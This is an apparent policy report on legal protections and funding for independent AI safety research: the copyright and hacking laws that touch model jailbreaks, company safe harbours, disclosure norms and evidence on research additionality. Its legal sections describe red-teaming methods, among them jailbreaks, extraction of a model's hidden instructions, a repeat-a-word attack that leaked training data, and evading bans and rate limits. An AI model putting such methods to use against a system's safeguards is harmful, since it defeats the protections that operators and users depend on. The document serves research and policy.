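It is hard to say how much research the old terms prevented. Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal discussions with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this left out people who had been deterred altogether. Many teams had published jailbreaks of leading models without apparent reprisal. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this work comes from groups with direct ties to the companies, and that less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk.

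### The Copyright Office's ruling of 2024

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in AI models, and the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked the office to extend it to research into other harmful outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the office doubted that section 1201 applied to this research.

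| Barrier | What researchers do | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or break the terms with an existing one | Someone who logs in with valid details hasn't bypassed the login system |
| Rate limits | Wait between requests, or switch internet addresses | A limit on speed doesn't require a key or process to gain access |
| Safeguards in the model and its filters | Write jailbreaks, or fine-tune the model | Countless ordinary prompts get through, and the system doesn't appear to process a jailbreak differently |

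The supporters also had to show that section 1201 was the obstacle to the research. The office concluded that the obstacle was instead the companies' control of their own servers, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. It added that granting an exemption could wrongly imply that similar research was illegal without one.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, agreed with the Copyright Office about accounts and rate limits but still supported an exemption. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden standing instructions could break the law, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress nevertheless adopted the office's advice in full.

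Although the office refused the researchers' request, its decision still helped them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a team threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over common jailbreaks can now point to the office's reasoning. But a court could disagree with that reasoning, and researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still be liable. The reasoning also doesn't cover the CFAA, the federal hacking law. Opening a new account after a ban probably doesn't violate section 1201, but it is the part of the university team's work most likely to cause trouble under the CFAA.

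The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of considering exemptions to section 1201. Petitions for new exemptions closed on 24 August 2026, and the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December as the deadline for supporters' evidence on ten proposed classes. Any exemption granted would last from October 2027 to October 2030. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, researchers would need specific examples of projects that section 1201 itself had stopped, and these may not exist.

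### Prosecutors and lawmakers

In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer.

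If the university team finds a way to read other customers' conversations, its work clearly fits the policy. It is less clear that a dangerous answer about poisons is a security flaw, and a chatbot that gives racist advice fits even less well. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it by January 2026. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

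A statute would be more dependable than the company promises and Justice Department policy that American researchers still mostly rely on. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues proposed adding AI services to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect researchers who study social media. They also wanted Congress to widen a Defense Department programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI models, so that it covered unsafe behaviour too.

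Portugal changed its cybercrime law in late 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce images of child abuse. Making such images is a crime even for a researcher, so a company's permission would not make the test legal.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers something close to the two safe harbours. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they have approved to test a model after its release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is strong protection, but the developer chooses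 the evaluators using its own published criteria, so the university team would have to apply first.

### Reporting what the study finds

Researchers who find a flaw in a model have to decide whom to tell. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. This waiting period is a custom from software security that gives a company time to fix a flaw but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret after that.

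That custom works less well for AI models. A software company can often fix a security flaw completely, while a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations working. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and the researcher who finds it may not know whom to contact at each.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 colleagues, proposes common rules for researchers' conduct and a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a developer could reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it was. Developers would run reporting programmes that covered all kinds of flaws and included legal safe harbours. A shared system would pass each report to every company whose product might have the same flaw.

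Some developers had already changed their terms. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research". Cohere allows deliberate attacks on its models if researchers report what they find, though the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the company makes no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

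In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This rule is sensible for someone who has found a way into a database, but the university team wants to measure how often the model gives dangerous answers, and under a strict reading it would have to stop after the first one.

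Companies also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions about dangerous biology. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the results helped OpenAI much more than they helped other researchers.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some of its terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else sues. HackerOne already had a safe harbour for research on traditional security flaws, and the new one covers problems specific to AI, such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards.

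HackerOne also says a company should not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to established practice in security research, and the company may not withdraw the protection afterwards. But there is no independent referee, so a serious dispute could still end up in court.

The protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A bank could authorise tests of a customer service chatbot it had built on an OpenAI model, but not tests of the model itself. The framework helps the university team only if the model's developer adopts it. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch on the AI protection separately.

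The commitments HackerOne announced mostly provide a legal safe harbour. They don't include a specific promise to keep accounts open, so an automated system could still suspend a researcher whom the company had promised not to sue. HackerOne has a financial reason to promote such promises, because it earns money when companies invite more testing, but the terms still look useful.

### Would a safe harbour protect malicious users?

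A developer might worry that anyone it caught asking for a bomb recipe would claim to be a researcher. A legal safe harbour handles this fairly well because the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period, avoid harming users, and stop testing if they came across private data. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used the answers would fail these conditions. The developer would lose very little protection, since its terms of service are unlikely to deter a criminal using a false name.

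Account protection is harder to arrange, because the developer has to decide while the person is still using the model. Suppose 20 researchers and 1,000 malicious users appeal against suspensions. If reviewers accept every researcher's appeal and 2% of the malicious users' appeals, half of the 40 restored accounts will belong to malicious users. A stricter review would shut out some of the researchers.

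Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers before they start. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the institution responsible. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Far fewer malicious users would apply through a university than would appeal against a ban, so reviewers would make fewer dangerous mistakes. This system would disadvantage people without an institution behind them, such as Southen, so developers would still need an appeals process.

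Safety testing can create new risks. A published jailbreak reaches people who could never have discovered it themselves, and a team that gets a model to produce a working recipe then has the recipe on its computers. Klyman and colleagues claim that testing adds no risk, since hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. Those governments may well find them, but that would not remove either danger. Researchers can reduce these dangers by removing harmful details from their papers and testing with harmless questions that the model refuses for similar reasons. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could reasonably ask researchers to register first.

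The Copyright Office objected that heavy automated testing costs the developer money, particularly if researchers open several free accounts to get around usage limits. A safe harbour could address this by requiring researchers to pay for their usage like anyone else.

### A legal right to platform data

Safe harbours protect researchers who already have access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to obtain data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

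A researcher applies to a national regulator with a plan to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or children's health, or how well a company is dealing with one. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator in the company's home country approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose an alternative.

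This procedure for non-public data opened in October 2025. Researchers already had a simpler right to study data that anyone can see on a platform, and companies resisted it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service, for example, forbade eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made access too difficult. A legal right evidently isn't enough to make companies cooperate, but it gives a regulator grounds to punish restrictive terms. American researchers can't ask for such a penalty.

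Article 40 can cover a chatbot that is part of a designated social network or search engine, but not a model offered separately. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Designation would bring at least that service under the law.

Even then, researchers would have a right to data about the service but no new right to attack the model. The data could still be very useful. The university team can measure how often its own prompts produce dangerous answers, but only the developer knows how often real users send similar prompts.

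Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers. An equivalent law for AI models could let a regulator vet a team and its research plan, then order the developer to keep the team's account open until the study is finished. If the EU gave the vetting to the AI Office instead of national regulators, the office's small evaluation unit would have to assess researchers' applications as well as models.

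## Does public support add research that would not have been done anyway?

Governments usually report the grants, tests and papers they have paid for, but these totals don't show how much research the money caused. If a university team would have studied sandbagging with a charity's money anyway, a government grant for the same project mainly frees the charity to spend its money elsewhere. Additionality is the share of funded research that would not have happened without the funding.

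To measure additionality, economists must estimate what the same people would have done without the money. Comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out is fairer than comparing them with all unsuccessful applicants. The broader comparison is misleading because funders try to choose the best teams, which would probably have achieved more anyway. For a new law, economists can compare an industry before and after it takes effect, preferably also looking at how companies less affected by the law changed over the same period.

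### Winners and near misses

The US Department of Energy gives small firms grants of about $150,000 to test new energy technologies. Officials rank the applicants in each contest, and a separate office decides how many will win. A firm ranked second may therefore win in one contest but lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared firms ranked just above and just below these cut-offs.

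The grants about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%, so about ten of every 19 winners that raised venture capital would have done so anyway. The share of firms that earned any revenue rose from 52% to 63%, so more than four-fifths of the winners with revenue would have had some without the grant.

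The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality.

Young firms benefited most. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that the effect on patents, weighted by later citations, fell by 20% with each previous award a firm had won. Follow-up grants of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* reports that the grants had no measurable effect in conventional technologies such as coal and gas.

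Howell could not see how firms spent the money or which patents came from the funded work. The method also provides little evidence about applicants far from the cut-off, including the outstanding ones that a funder may care about most.

Later studies of other schemes have had mixed results. Santoleri et al., in *The effects of R&D grants*, found sizable benefits from a European scheme, but firms that received its quality stamp without money did no better than before. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a set of slides, contrasts Howell's result with a study of Italian firms that found no overall effect.

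In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell describes a similar comparison at the US Air Force. Contests that let firms propose their own ideas led to more patents, more venture capital and more military use of the technology. Contests on narrowly specified topics had no measurable effect. These results somewhat support open calls like the Alignment Project's, although firms selling to an air force have little in common with alignment theorists.

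Public money can also affect research by people who never receive it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's institutes fund applications in order of score until the money runs out, so success near the cut-off is largely a matter of luck.

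Azoulay and colleagues estimated how public funding affected companies' patents. They used the extra money that a research area receives when an unexpectedly high number of its applications near the cut-off win. Suppose an area has ten such applications, each for $1.6 million. On average, five would win, bringing in $8 million. If seven win, the area gets an extra $3.2 million.

NBER's *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* counted all the related patents in each area, including those that did not cite NIH research. The total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private research. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. The paper roughly values the extra patents at $14 million to $30 million.

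This is good evidence that public research need not displace private research, at least in medicine. However, patents are a poor measure of AI safety research, because useful tests and failed replications rarely lead to patents.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy and estimated that non-defence government research had returned 140% to 210% since the Second World War. This high average suggests that public research was worthwhile overall, but it can't show whether any particular programme was.

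Public money may change what happens to a project's results even when a private funder would have paid for it. In another study that Howell reviews, university researchers who lost federal funding published less, became twice as likely to be inventors on a patent, and were about half as likely to found a high-tech company. This was partly because private funders provided money instead and kept more control over the results. A public grant for AI safety could therefore make results more open even if the research would have been done anyway.

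### Higher pay instead of more research

Most research money goes on salaries. If a government increases funding faster than new researchers can train, employers compete for the existing ones and drive up their pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used American pay data to show that this had happened, especially to physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. It concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

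Engineers in fields with little connection to defence did not get the same pay rises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about Goolsbee's work. This makes it more likely that government spending was the cause. The energy grants Howell studied had a similar effect inside the winning firms, where employment rose by 19% but the total wage bill rose by 29%.

Higher pay also affects organisations that receive no public money, because they have to match it. Let B be what the whole field would spend without a public programme, G the programme's budget, and a its additionality. If pay makes up a share s of research costs and rises by a proportion w, the net amount of new research, at the old prices, is

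(B + aG) / (1 + sw) − B

A £27 million programme, the size of the Alignment Project, would raise spending on the field by £16.2 million if 60% of its funding were additional. If pay makes up 70% of the field's costs and rises by 2%, those costs rise by 1.4%. If the field would otherwise spend £200 million over the same period, the programme adds (200 + 16.2) / 1.014 − 200, or £13.2 million of research. All the inputs except the £27 million are illustrative.

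| Additionality | No rise in pay | 2% rise | 5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £24.3 million | £21.2 million | £16.7 million |
| 60% | £16.2 million | £13.2 million | £8.9 million |
| 30% | £8.1 million | £5.2 million | £1.1 million |

Even a 2% pay rise costs about £3 million in this example because every employer in the field has to pay it. In the worst case shown, £27 million buys barely £1 million of new research.

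Higher pay should attract more people over time, which would shrink the loss. A funder can also reduce it by recruiting from outside the field, as the Alignment Project did. These recruits may do alignment work that would not otherwise have been done, although some of it will replace research in their own subjects.

### Do rules lead to more research?

In 1991 the business professor Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more innovative and competitive. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions of this idea, now known as the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that rules stimulate certain kinds of innovation. The narrow version is that rules do so if they specify a result and leave the method open. The strong version is that companies overlook profitable ideas until a rule makes them search, so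 innovation can more than pay for the cost of complying.

Jaffe and Palmer compared what American manufacturing industries spent on controlling pollution with what they later spent on research. Within each industry, a 10% rise in spending on pollution control was followed by a rise of about 1.5% in research spending. Industries with high pollution control costs did less research than others, which seems to count against Porter, but many of these were low-tech industries that had never done much research.

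The study found no detectable effect on patents. It also didn't establish whether companies had taken the extra research money from other projects. Pollution spending is an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, because a company that finds a clever way to comply may spend less. The data covered factories and did not include exhaust standards for cars.

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) studied those standards using 2,098 patents on exhaust control from 1970 to 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, then fell and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s. It rose again as Congress tightened the rules in 1990. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded, and the general trend in car patents did not explain the pattern.

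The timing fits the law well, but the study had no comparison group of similar companies that the rules did not cover. Lee and colleagues also did not know whether companies had cut other research to pay for this work.

Gessner (2025), in *Shifting Gears*, found a better comparison in Europe, where carmakers had to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars. Many relied on diesels, which emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol cars. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, buyers turned away from diesels, and the target suddenly became harder to meet for the carmakers that had relied on them most. This put more pressure on those carmakers' suppliers than on other suppliers, for a reason that had little to do with the suppliers' own research plans.

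For each percentage point the standard tightened, suppliers filed 11.2% more patent applications for low-emission technology the following year, or about 1.3 more for the average supplier. Gessner found no evidence that they patented less for conventional engines, and only weak evidence that their patenting rose overall. It is therefore unclear whether the low-emission patents came from additional research or from effort moved from other work.

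To help AI safety, a rule might only need to redirect research. A law that moved engineers from making models more capable to finding out whether models deceive people would achieve much of its purpose. The law would do less good if developers took staff from long-term safety research to write compliance reports, or if it kept useful products off the market, as Peltzman argued the 1962 drug law had done.

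In Gessner's study, the increase came from suppliers that already had expertise in clean technology. A safety duty may likewise produce little research where few people know how to do it.

### What the figures on AI safety can tell

AI safety research has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026.

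| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled in 2024, but this should not be credited to the institutes that the British and American governments had just founded. Many researchers were moving to language models anyway after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Alignment Project did not open until 2025, too late to contribute to the increase.

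Most of the growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, about 16% did (150 of the 954 papers the researchers could check). The field might have grown without dedicated funding, or earlier grants may have paid for the methods and training that newcomers now use. A count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

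The totals also depend on what counts as safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers a much wider range of AI research up to 2023, found that safety research was growing fast but still a very small part of the whole. Even the 2026 update of that dataset, described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, stops at 2024.

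None of these counts shows whether the research would have been done without public support, and there seems to be no causal study yet of any public AI safety programme. The newest measures could hardly have been studied this way yet, since AISI announced the Alignment Project's grants in February 2026 and the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models that August.

Additionality therefore has to be judged case by case. It is probably high when only a government can do the work, as with tests that use classified weapons knowledge. CAISI probably also added something by finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had released the product without finding them, though it might have found them later.

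A public grant is less likely to add research when it goes to well-known researchers who have other funding. LawZero had raised about $30 million from donors before it received its Alignment Project grant, and Resolution already has a much larger private grant. As with the energy firms that had already won several awards, another public grant might change little for such groups, but it could change much more for a mathematician who has never worked on AI.

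### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

A government could add safety research and still speed up the dangers it wants to reduce. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. Interpretability research can have similar effects. In 2022, Stanford researchers designing a new kind of language model used test tasks inspired by Anthropic's interpretability work.

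Evidence from medical research suggests that such spillovers are common. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Funders have little control over who uses the results of the research they choose to support.

Supporters of safety research can reply that developers would probably have found many of the same capability improvements soon afterwards without it, because they already spend heavily on making models more useful. Some safety work also offers little commercial benefit. For example, a better way to catch a model sabotaging an experiment does not make the model better at chemistry.

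The evidence is mixed. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. More capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks, so a researcher could appear to improve safety just by making a model more capable. Other safety measures did not show this pattern. In the competition AISI held with Gray Swan, general ability also explained little of agents' resistance to attacks.

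These comparisons show which safety problems might go away as models improve, but nobody has a good estimate of how much safety research speeds up that improvement. A public funder can still reduce the risk of speeding it up by favouring monitoring, replication and tests for deception over general training methods. Developers also have the least reason to pay for this kind of work, so funding it should add more research that would not have been done anyway.

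### Do developers spend less when governments spend more?

A developer might reduce its own testing if AISI tests its model's safeguards for free. If a government spends £10 million on tests and developers cut £6 million from theirs, total spending rises by only £4 million. The other £6 million of public money covers testing that wealthy companies would have paid for themselves.

Studies in other fields differ on how often public funding displaces private funding. In medicine, Azoulay and colleagues found that public funding increased private patenting overall. Howell found that early energy grants did not displace private money on average, but seemed to when they went to larger firms that had won many grants. Frontier AI developers resemble those firms more than they resemble start-ups with untested technology.

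Outsiders can't tell whether public support adds to AI safety research without seeing developers' safety budgets. OpenAI disbanded its team on aligning superhuman AI in May 2024, about six months after Britain founded its AI Safety Institute. Departing staff blamed the company's priorities, and there is no sign that government testing influenced the decision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project was extra money for alignment research. In 2023 the company had offered $10 million in alignment grants of its own, and the contribution may have replaced another scheme like that one.

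Total spending on safety could also be misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year. A developer whose revenue grew that fast could double its safety budget and still spend a much smaller share of its revenue on safety.

When public research displaces a company's own safety work, it does less harm if the public work is independent. A government test that replaces a company's test still adds an outside check. Legal duties also limit how much safety work a developer can cut. The EU's code calls for companies to evaluate their own models even when outsiders also test them. Governments could learn more about displacement by requiring each large developer to report how many staff and how much computing it devotes to safety, with a common definition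 of what counts as safety work.

### How to measure the Alignment Project's effect

AISI could use applications to the Alignment Project to study whether the project's funding adds research that would not have been done anyway. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If AISI kept the final panel's scores, an outside economist could compare the teams just above the funding cut-off with those just below it.

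The most useful question would be whether each team had carried out its proposed project within two years, and who had paid for it. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had won could also judge the quality of the resulting papers and whether the work was likely to make models more capable.

Suppose 16 of the 20 teams just above the cut-off completed their projects, as did 8 of the 20 just below it. Half of the funded teams' completed projects would then probably have happened anyway, so additionality would be about 50%. Completion rates would differ by 40 percentage points, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 68 points. The study could show that the grants had some effect, but not whether it was modest or very large.

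Including all 101 teams would narrow the interval to about 22 to 58 points if the completion rates stayed the same. But the comparison would be less fair, because the highest- and lowest-scoring teams probably differed in other ways.

The rejected teams also received several weeks of advice from AISI's scientists while they improved their proposals. If that advice helped them continue without a grant, the comparison would understate what the programme as a whole added. The economist could check for this by also following teams that narrowly missed the shortlist and got no advice.

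Another difficulty is that AISI may not have a single ranking. Proposals had to meet each of five criteria, and some funders could apply their own scoring. The economist would need the records of the final decisions to find out which rejected proposals had come close to being funded.

This comparison would miss effects on people who never applied. If the grants raised salaries across the field, funded and rejected teams would both have to pay more, so comparing them would not show the increase. If a funded team hired a researcher away from a rejected one, the grant would look more effective than it was. The economist would therefore also need data on pay and hiring.

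In its next academic grant programme, AISI could make the comparison between funded and unfunded proposals much more reliable by holding a lottery among those that reviewers consider equally good. The British Academy has awarded some of its small research grants this way since 2022. Reviewers would still reject weak proposals and fund outstanding ones directly.
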